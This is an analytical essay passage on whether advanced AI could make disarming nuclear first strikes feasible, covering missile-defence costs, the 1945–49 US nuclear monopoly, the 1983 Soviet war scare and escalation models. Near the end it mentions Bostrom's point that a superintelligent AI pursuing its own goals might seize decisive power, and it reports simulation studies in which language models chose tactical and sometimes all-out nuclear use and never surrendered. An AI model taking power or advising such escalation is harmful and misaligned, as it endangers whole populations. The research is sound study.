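Pimpale replies that production also involves office work, and that most of the price of components comes from engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military products because of their paperwork and the higher wages of staff with security clearances. These are good points, and if AI halved production costs as well, the overall reduction would be roughly fourfold or sixfold.

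Other evidence lowers the estimate. Some of the research spending goes on propellant, test facilities and hardware, which AI cannot eliminate. Both companies also spend heavily on developing new products, whereas a factory making 7,800 identical interceptors would spread its research costs over all of them. Production would therefore account for more of each interceptor's price. Pimpale cites a study that ranks aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure measures how much of the work AI could affect, not how much money it would save.

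Launch companies may also not pass lower costs on to the buyer. Stein and colleagues cite reports that a Falcon 9 launch cost SpaceX as little as $15 million, while customers pay $74 million. Cheaper launches would not change the budget much in any case, because the CBO already assumes a low launch price and launches still make up less than 5 per cent of the orbital layer's cost.

This evidence supports a two- to sixfold reduction better than a tenfold one. However, Pimpale leaves out advances in robotics, and a superintelligence might design interceptors that are much simpler to make or run factories with hardly any workers. Under those conditions, nobody can rule out a hundredfold reduction, and the accounts of two launch companies provide little evidence for or against one.

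### Whether the other side could keep up

Pimpale, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, and Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (interviewed by 80,000 Hours) agree on most of the technical obstacles. They differ on how much time the defending state would have and what it could do in that time.

| Point of dispute | Pimpale | *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Winter-Levy and Lalwani |
|---|---|---|---|
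| Size of the lead | Large enough to make only the leader's weapons cheap | Large against Russia, probably not against China | Dangerous if AI advances faster than rivals adapt |
| Building time | Short, because AI speeds up design and production | Years, long enough for rivals to respond | Years, plus slow testing and bureaucracy |
| Defender's own AI | Weak by assumption | Decides the outcome in the long run | Useful, but many defences do not need it |
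| Cheap countermeasures | The leader can outspend them | Decoys and camouflage favour the defender | Decoys, netting and faster launchers favour the defender |
| Delivery without missiles | Left out | A serious gap in any missile defence | A serious gap in any missile defence |

Much of the dispute about time is over whether the leader can build its new system faster than the defender can notice it and respond. If it can, it gets a window in which to attack. Suppose an interceptor network takes three years to build, the defender notices it after six months, and countermeasures take two more years. The countermeasures are then ready six months before the network. If AI cuts the building time to one year and the defender takes as long as before to respond, the leader has a window of 18 months.

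*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* relies on the slower case, in which a missile defence takes years to deploy. Even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome gave rivals about three years to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. SpaceX, the world's fastest satellite builder, took more than six years after its first large batch in 2019 to get 10,000 Starlink satellites into service. Pimpale would answer that a country with automated engineers could do it faster. They could plausibly speed up design, but the country would still need factories, rockets and tests, and everyone would see the satellites going up.

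Winter-Levy's more worrying example is a state that improves only the software that analyses the pictures and signals it already collects. Its rivals might not notice the change, so they would have no reason to hurry their countermeasures, and the window of vulnerability could stay open for a long time. This applies mainly to finding launchers, since a missile defence also needs hardware. He also notes that armed forces rarely adopt new technology as fast as it arrives, especially when a mistake could provoke the attack they want to prevent.

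The defender's own AI matters less in the short run than the essay suggests, because a crew can hide a mobile launcher without any AI. A country without good AI would, however, fall further behind each year in the engineering needed for more demanding countermeasures, such as a new submarine or a fast-burning missile. Pimpale assumes that the leader could counter every new silo or launcher more cheaply than the defender could build it. This seems doubtful for mobile launchers, because the leader would have to see through cheap deceptions as well as pay for weapons.

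The defender could also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of kilometres, and other options include stealth bombers, cruise missiles and bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. Interceptors in orbit could not stop a torpedo. It might take days to arrive, but retaliation does not have to be quick to deter. The attacker would have to find these weapons too. Hiding bombs abroad would be especially dangerous because the discovery of just one could start the war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that a desperate state might threaten to release an engineered disease.

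Some governments might accept less than complete success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between scholars who think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter and officials who see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. American policy has long favoured limiting damage. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 180 would be left. A leader could consider that a great improvement and still have no sane reason to start a war. The argument for limiting damage is stronger for a leader who believes war is coming anyway.

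Pimpale thinks political restraint could also weaken. More accurate missiles would allow much smaller nuclear warheads that cause little or no fallout, and he estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. States have been willing to start wars that killed that many people. The estimate excludes retaliation, which would kill far more people if the attack failed.

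### How the answer differs between countries

Against Russia, missile defence would have to stop the missiles that survived separate attacks on each part of the arsenal. On assumptions generous to the attacker, a strike destroys every bomber, 99 per cent of the 126 silos, 95 per cent of the 198 mobile launchers and every submarine but one. That leaves an average of about 27 missiles, with one in a silo, ten on mobile launchers and 16 on the submarine. If interceptors stop nine in ten, about three get through, carrying roughly ten warheads in total. Even if interceptors stop 99 in 100, there is only a 76 per cent chance that no missile gets through.

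Proving that the system would work would be a bigger obstacle than paying for it. At the CBO's ratio, aiming two interceptors at each of the submarine's 16 missiles would require about 12,500 interceptors in orbit, some on paths that cross the Arctic. They would cost $275 billion at today's estimated price, or $27 billion after a tenfold cut. The United States could afford either, but it could not prove beforehand that the system would work, because a first strike would be the first full test of the tracking, the sabotage of command links and the interceptors together. Russia would also have watched the satellites go up for years before the strike.

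A disarming strike on Russia therefore looks infeasible with any currently foreseeable AI. A superintelligence with a lead of several years could make one feasible if Russia responded slowly, but the attacker would still have little reason to be sure that the strike would work.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces could become obsolete while it kept its warheads. A rival might then outlast Russia, as the United States outlasted the Soviet Union, or extract concessions each too small to justify nuclear war, though the essay acknowledges that nobody can predict which demand a leader will refuse. Winter-Levy doubts that this kind of pressure works. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but have had little success in making it give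 up anything it values.

China's stored warheads make it more vulnerable than Russia day to day, but it is also better able to respond. It has its own AI companies, a huge manufacturing base and a fast-growing arsenal. The October test suggests that China could both build an interceptor network in orbit and threaten an American one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even if the United States won the race to AGI, it would probably not be able to disarm China, because each year of American uncertainty would give China another year to strengthen its forces. That seems right unless the American lead opens within months and China fails to notice. Such a lead would be most dangerous in the next few years, while many Chinese warheads are still in storage.

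The other nuclear states differ greatly in how hard they would be to disarm, though the essay treats them all as much easier. A British submarine can carry 16 missiles, more than the CBO's limit of ten, so disarming Britain still depends on finding the one submarine on patrol. An attacker that knew Pakistan's storage sites would need few interceptors, if any. Russia or China could attempt such a strike before it had the means to threaten the United States.

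Golden Dome is best suited to defending against North Korea. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 150 launchers would have a 22 per cent chance of destroying them all. A defence that stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles would raise the chance of no missile getting through from 22 to 86 per cent. But Golden Dome would mainly protect American cities. North Korea's shorter-range missiles burn briefly and at low altitude, where interceptors in orbit can hardly reach them, so South Korea and Japan would have to rely on their own defences.

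## How the United States used its nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Between its first atomic test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have tried to preserve that position by force, and some prominent people urged it to. Those four years are the nearest precedent for current proposals for one-sided disarmament. A large difference is that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so the United States would only have had to stop it from building any.

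### A small and secret stockpile

The official count in the table comes from the Department of Energy (1993). The last column shows the higher counts that Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* for a reference work on American statistics.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Built that year | Bombs, Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
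| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

Gartner's figures are higher in every year, but in both series the arsenal stayed very small for three years and then grew quickly. The 170 bombs of 1949 had a combined yield of about 4.2 megatons, an average of roughly 25 kilotons, which is a little more than the yield of the Nagasaki bomb.

Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. Senator Brien McMahon asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). People who called publicly for an ultimatum to Moscow were therefore guessing whether the United States could carry out the threat.

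### The Baruch Plan

American officials first tried to use international agreements to keep other countries from building the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, had warned before the bomb existed that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, they thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security after that. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and develop atomic technology, so that no country could do so alone.

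Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had little faith in deterrence and told the delegates that the "terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority would control production and research, and its inspectors would monitor every country. Baruch also wanted "condign punishments" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

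Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) emphasises the voting rules, under which decisions would be made by a majority, which the United States could count on. The two sides also disagreed about the order of events, as Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once the control system was working, while Gromyko wanted a ban and the destruction of all bombs first. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its programme while the United States still had the bomb.

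Even a fairer plan might have failed. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale effort to build a Soviet bomb. The same dispute about the order of steps would probably arise if the holder of a superintelligence proposed a disarmament agreement, because other states would have to disarm while the holder kept its advantage.

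### Russell's ultimatum

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its enemy to be stronger later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because an enemy attack seems imminent. Nobody thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent in the 1940s, so the proposals of those years were for preventive war, or for an ultimatum that might lead to one.

The best-known advocate was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He believed that only a world government could prevent nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to one. In an early post-war article, "Humanity's Last Chance", he proposed a confederation led by the United States that the Soviet Union would be pressed to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he wrote, a "casus belli would not be difficult to find". According to *BR to Bulletin of the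 Atomic Scientists* (Russell, 1946), five American periodicals refused a 1946 article of his on the same subject before the Bulletin printed it.

Russell (1948) was blunter in a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*. He recalled urging the countries that favoured international control to "threaten Russia with war unless Russia agreed to come in and permit inspection". He expected Soviet armies to overrun western Europe in such a war, and most of its educated people to die in labour camps. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while", he wrote, and he did not expect the Russians to yield without one. But military strategists had persuaded him that it would be better to wait, because in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than 16 months after he wrote the letter.

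Historians still argue over whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted a conditional threat meant to avoid war. Much of the dispute concerns a talk at Westminster School in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, later a British chancellor, heard it as a schoolboy and remembered Russell recommending a nuclear strike before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In the printed text, Russell compares an early war, a later and far more destructive one, and submission, but only as the options "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". Blitz points out that Russell preferred a fourth outcome, in which the Soviet Union accepted international control.

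Blitz is probably right about what Russell preferred, but the distinction matters less for policy, because a government that issues an ultimatum it expects the other side to reject has more or less decided on war. Russell also never answered the American diplomat George Kennan's 1947 warning that open threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down, even if common sense favoured it.

The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly went further, saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quote is second-hand, from a magazine article published after his death.

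### What the planners expected

In October 1948 the US Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. Six officers from the Air Force, Army and Navy, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, reported in May 1949. The war plan they assessed, called TROJAN, assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. American bombers would attack 70 cities in about 30 days, using most of the stockpile. The Air Force had enough target information for only 30 of the cities, so it would have to photograph the other 40 after the war began.

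In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and injure 4 million more. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently, and aircraft fuel to run short quickly. But the officers did not expect a surrender. They thought the bombing would unite most Soviet citizens against the United States and increase their will to fight.

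The offensive also would not stop the Soviet army from advancing rapidly into western Europe. The officers used an intelligence estimate that Soviet troops would reach the Rhine in five to ten days and the Pyrenees within two months. That estimate did not account for atomic attacks, but the officers concluded that bombing would mainly weaken the army later, as its fuel and equipment ran out.

Even these results assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs were studying the chances of delivery separately. If only half the bombs got through, the estimated deaths fell to about 1.5 million. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) of the aiming point, an error that matters far more when the target is a single factory than when it is a city.

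The planners had set some bombs aside for Soviet atomic installations, but Harmon and colleagues found too little confirmed information to assign any of these bombs to specific targets. They also had no evidence that the attacks on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme by chance. Three and a half months before the first Soviet test, the United States had no plan that would reliably have stopped the Soviet bomb, even though its planned attacks would have killed millions of people.

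The officers still wanted the atomic bomb, which they called the only way to quickly inflict serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and they recommended preparing to deliver as many as possible.

### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint in the first three years. With 13 bombs in 1947, the Air Force could not have carried out anything like TROJAN. But the shortage was itself partly a result of restraint. The government built only 11 bombs in 1946 and 1947 together. Technical problems slowed production, but a government intent on exploiting its monopoly would presumably have tried harder to solve them.

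American leaders may also have held back because they thought they had more time, but this was probably not the main reason. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A mistake of four years would certainly have made waiting look safer than it was. But if it had been the main reason for restraint, the Soviet test should have changed American policy. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union probably had only a handful, and American leaders again decided not to attack.

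NSC-68, the secret policy paper that set out American strategy in April 1950, gives reasons for that decision. It describes preventive war as "generally unacceptable to Americans" and responsibility for a surprise attack as "morally corrosive", and says that building a satisfactory international order afterwards would be difficult. It also predicts that many people in western Europe would doubt that such a war was just. These objections seem to have been sincere, but they applied mainly to starting a war. The same government had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and was ready to bomb 70 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked first.

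Throughout the period, the Soviet army would probably have occupied Western Europe if the United States had attacked the Soviet Union. American intelligence on Soviet atomic sites was also poor, so an attack would have put America's allies at risk without much prospect of preserving the monopoly. This seems the strongest military explanation for why the United States did not attack.

The monopoly won the United States few concessions. While it lasted, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Stalin could reasonably doubt that the United States would use its few bombs over any of these, which suggests that being the only country with a weapon gives limited leverage when using it would have such serious consequences.

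### How large the gain would have to be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for when a first strike looks worthwhile. A strike costs *I*. With probability *p* it succeeds and brings a gain of *V*, and otherwise the attacker suffers damage *D*. If holding back is worth zero, the attacker breaks even when

pV − (1 − p)D − I = 0

The gain therefore has to be at least

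V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

The table sets *I* at zero and *D* at 1,000, in arbitrary units.

| Chance of success | Gain required |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 |
| 0.37 | about 1,700 |
| 0.9 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1 |

The second row uses the earlier example of 100 launchers, where the attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one. In the lower rows, reducing the chance of failure tenfold reduces the required gain roughly tenfold. An AI system that raised the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent would therefore make a strike far more tempting.

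In 1949, the damage, *D*, would have been mostly the loss of western Europe. If the aim was to end the Soviet atomic programme, the chance of success, *p*, must have been low, because the planners did not know where to aim. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the gain would have had to be at least nine times the damage to justify an attack.

The formula's most important simplification is that waiting costs nothing. Tan assumes this because a state that does not attack survives under mutual deterrence. Supporters of preventive war disagreed, since they expected a worse war later. If waiting carries an expected loss of *W*, the required gain falls to

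V = (I + (1 − p)D − W) / p

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a later war that would also cause damage of 1,000, so *W* is 10. If the strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, the required gain is zero, and a leader might attack only to avoid that war. In this simple case, attacking looks better whenever the later war seems more likely than the failure of the strike, so a leader who exaggerates the risk of war could attack when waiting would be safer.

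The attacker also has to estimate *p*. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.999, as a leader's advisers estimate, or 0.9, the average is about 0.95 and the required gain rises from 1 to 53. The formula assumes that every failure is equally bad, although one surviving missile would do far less damage than a hundred. It also assumes that the gain lasts, but the Soviet Union could have rebuilt bombed laboratories unless someone occupied the country. Deaths abroad count only if the attacker includes them in the cost.

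Tan introduces the formula to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy artificial general intelligence. In his model of the race, a misaligned AI harms both countries whichever one deploys it, so holding back gives no protection and a larger potential catastrophe deters neither side. This reasoning does not apply to a disarming strike, because a country can normally avoid retaliation by not attacking.

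### How far the precedent applies to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers the American monopoly when asking whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. He describes two ways the United States might have tried to form one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened or destroyed any rival's nuclear industry, or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong international authority, as it attempted with the Baruch Plan. He suggests that human organisations may hold back from this because of limited ambitions, uncertainty, internal disagreement and the drawbacks of a takeover. A superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might have fewer such inhibitions.

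The comparison is weaker for a human government that controls an aligned AI. The nuclear lead was bound to close, because other countries knew the bomb worked and could build their own. Russell's argument for urgency depended on the lead closing. A lead in AI might instead widen if the AI speeds up its own improvement. The leader could then wait, but its rivals would have more reason to act early, possibly by attacking its AI projects. A widening lead also would not necessarily make it easier to disarm others. The American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 841 in 1952, but attacking the Soviet Union became more dangerous once it had a few bombs of its own.

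A superintelligence might also disarm a country without killing many people, for example by disabling launchers or cutting communications. This would remove much of the moral objection that restrained American leaders, and better sensors would ease the shortage of military intelligence. A government today could therefore face weaker restraints than the Truman administration did, at least if it believed its method would work. However, a failed strike would be much more dangerous, because the Soviet Union of 1949 could retaliate mainly with its army, while every target today would already have nuclear weapons.

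## Fear of a first strike: the Soviet alarm of 1981 to 1984

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared for an American nuclear attack that the United States was not planning. The episode shows that proposals to disarm states with AI could provoke a similar reaction, even before anyone can carry them out.

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a programme to detect preparations for a nuclear first strike. It was called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what outsiders know about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official record of American foreign policy summarises what he told his debriefers in 1985. He said Soviet leaders thought the United States was gaining a strategic advantage and might attack without any crisis beforehand, probably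 during a military exercise. They particularly feared the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany in late 1983, because it might kill them before they could respond.

Some Soviet officials concluded that they might have to strike preemptively at the first sign of American preparations. They worried about moments of weakness, such as the weeks when army trucks were used for the harvest. In 1984 the army did not send its trucks to the harvest, apparently for the only time since the Second World War.

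### Looking for signs of an attack

Many of RYaN's indicators were ordinary events. Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew later published KGB instructions to officers in London, who were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings and watch for blood collection drives. They were also to report any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors give blood for free.

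A list like this produces false alarms even if every report is accurate. If an agency watches 300 signs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary week, about 15 will look suspicious in an average week. Analysts who expect an attack can find a pattern among them. KGB officers also had reasons to exaggerate. The London office ignored the requests until it realised that Moscow was serious, and in the summer of 1983 it sent reports. Gordievsky, who never believed in the threat, thought these reports might have fed the alarm.

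RYaN also had a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes it, drawing on a 1990 investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House. The model combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, some of them reported by agents abroad. By 1984 its estimate of Soviet power was 45 per cent of the American level.

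This score was a poor measure of the danger of attack. A country with less than half its rival's power can still retaliate, and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. Because the model included economic factors, the score could also fall when the Soviet economy did badly, even if the United States did nothing new. An AI system could process far more data than RYaN, but it would have the same weakness if its designers treated relative strength as evidence of hostile intent.

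### The autumn of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, not rocket flames.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Jones and colleagues list features that could have alarmed Soviet observers. In the larger manoeuvres that included Able Archer, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Commanders practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

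Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on alert on the evening of 2 November, just before the exercise began. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. One squadron asked to leave the usual jamming equipment off its aircraft because of an unexpected weight problem, and American analysts suspected that it was loading weapons it had never carried. Warsaw Pact forces also moved nuclear weapons from storage to combat units by helicopter. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft available for combat.

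The commander of US air forces in Europe, General Billy Minter, asked his intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, whether to raise the alert level of real American forces. Perroots advised him to wait. A month later Perroots read a report that the Soviet alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1989 that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen the report in time.

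According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected a Western attack to begin from an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO was then simulating. A real American alert would have matched their prediction.

### How close it came to war

The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders were "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It criticised American intelligence agencies for telling President Reagan in 1984, with great confidence, that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

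Others think the board overstated the danger. A CIA analysis from December 1983, listed by the National Security Archive, described Moscow as "playing up" the risk of war. In May 1984, American analysts argued that if Soviet leaders had expected an attack, they would have alerted more than a few air units. A later CIA memorandum suggested that Yuri Andropov, the former KGB chief who became Soviet leader in 1982, might have exaggerated the threat to win military support. Gordievsky wondered whether RYaN was a political ploy, and he knew nothing of the November alert. The historians Simon Miles and Mark Kramer, working from Soviet and East European records, also reject the claim that the exercise nearly caused a war. The *Editorial Note* concludes that the reason for the Soviet response remains unclear.

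The sceptics are probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week. Leaders who expected a first strike would surely have readied their strategic missile forces, which do not seem to have joined the alert. But the situation could still have become dangerous. Soviet aircraft were on alert, possibly with nuclear weapons, and an American general was considering putting his own forces on alert. Each side could have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

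In January 1984, Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, thought Soviet leaders were not very worried about an immediate war but were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power five to ten years later. Fear of an immediate war encourages a pre-emptive attack, while fear of a later shift in power encourages a preventive one. A government that watches a rival pull ahead in AI is more likely to have the second fear, and reassurance about the rival's present intentions will not remove it.

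### How fear of attack feeds on itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he fears the burglar will, and the burglar, who can guess this, has a reason to shoot first. Two nuclear states can reason about each other in the same way.

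1. Each state prefers peace to war, but would rather strike first than be struck first.
2. The first state sees a small chance that the second will attack, which gives it some reason to strike first.
3. The second state recognises this and now has more to fear than before.
4. The first state expects the second to be more afraid, and so more likely to attack, and its own fear grows again.

How far this goes depends on what a first strike would gain. Suppose being struck first costs a state *D*, striking first costs it *C*, and peace costs nothing. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, striking first looks better when

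p > C / D

If both sides' weapons would survive an attack, striking first is almost as bad as being struck. With *C* at 95 and *D* at 100, a state would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before it struck. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons and reduce *C* to 30, the state would only have to be more than 30 per cent sure. Counterforce weapons therefore make a frightened state more dangerous, even if it does not want to conquer anyone.

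A simple model shows how the fear can grow. Let *a* be the chance that each state would attack without being afraid, and let *k* be the number of percentage points by which that chance rises for every point of fear. If each state estimates the other's behaviour correctly, the fear settles at

p = a / (1 − k)

| Strength of reaction, *k* | Final fear if *a* is 1% | Final fear if *a* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
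| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 50% |

Real leaders do not react in such a regular way, and they can choose to break the cycle, as Perroots did by advising Minter to wait. The model is still useful because it separates two effects of AI. Talk of disarming rivals raises *a*, while doubts about whether weapons would survive raise *k*. When *k* is high, even a small rise in suspicion has a large effect.

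Public claims about AI could raise both. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with other technologies, makes it newly possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. The evidence that anyone could track all of them at once is much weaker, but a planner in Moscow or Beijing might not want to rely on that. AI capabilities are also hard to assess from outside. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that states can count a rival's ships and missiles but have no comparable way to measure its AI. It cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead.

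### What a frightened state may do first

Jones and colleagues report that during the war scare the Soviet Union cut the time it needed to launch submarine missiles to 20 minutes and moved nuclear-capable bombers and artillery closer to NATO. A state that feared AI-enabled counterforce could take similar steps years before the capability existed, and some of those steps would be much safer than others.

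| Reaction | Effect on deterrence | Effect on the risk of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Protects missiles that an attack would destroy | Large increase, because leaders must trust sensors within minutes |
| Delegated launch authority | Makes killing the leaders less useful | Large increase, because more people can start a war |
| Dispersal | Makes weapons harder to find | Small if routine, larger if it begins in a crisis |
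| Larger arsenal | Gives an attacker more targets | Some increase, and rivals may respond by building more |

Launch on warning is the most dangerous of these during a scare, because fear changes how leaders interpret an alarm. Suppose sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If leaders think the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, they should conclude that an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If they think the chance of an attack is one in 100, they should conclude that an alarm from the same sensors has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. Petrov doubted the alarm in September 1983, but an officer who shared the KGB's fears might have believed it.

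Delegation adds a constant risk of wrongful launch. If 200 commanders could each fire without further permission, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 2 per cent a year and 18 per cent over a decade. Requiring two or more people to agree would reduce the risk but also make it easier for an attacker to prevent retaliation. An automatic system such as the one Soviet planners considered for Perimeter would replace these human errors with technical ones.

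Dispersal and larger arsenals do more to restore deterrence, because more weapons are likely to survive an attack. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, as in the earlier example, doubling the launchers from 100 to 200 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent. A larger arsenal takes years to build, however, and may look to a rival like preparation for a first strike. Dispersal is quicker but can cause alarm if it starts suddenly. A state would do better to disperse its launchers routinely in peacetime, so that a rival does not see them leave their bases for the first time during a crisis.

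### What AI models advise in simulated crises

A frightened government might also ask an AI system for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead imaginary nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

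At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A model's game against a copy of itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
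| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

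GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline, but in every game with one. This matters for a disarming strike because a leader who expects to lose the ability to retaliate also faces a kind of deadline. Claude's rate of all-out war was zero, but with only 14 appearances, its true rate could be as high as 19 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

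The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action on a turn usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model could therefore win by using nuclear weapons, and the deaths they caused did not affect its score.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use with a different design. The researchers gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios as multiple-choice questions, along with 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

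Some of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, and an average game involved about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half of games of that length would include it. The rest probably comes from the rules, the pressure that builds up over a game and the choice of models.

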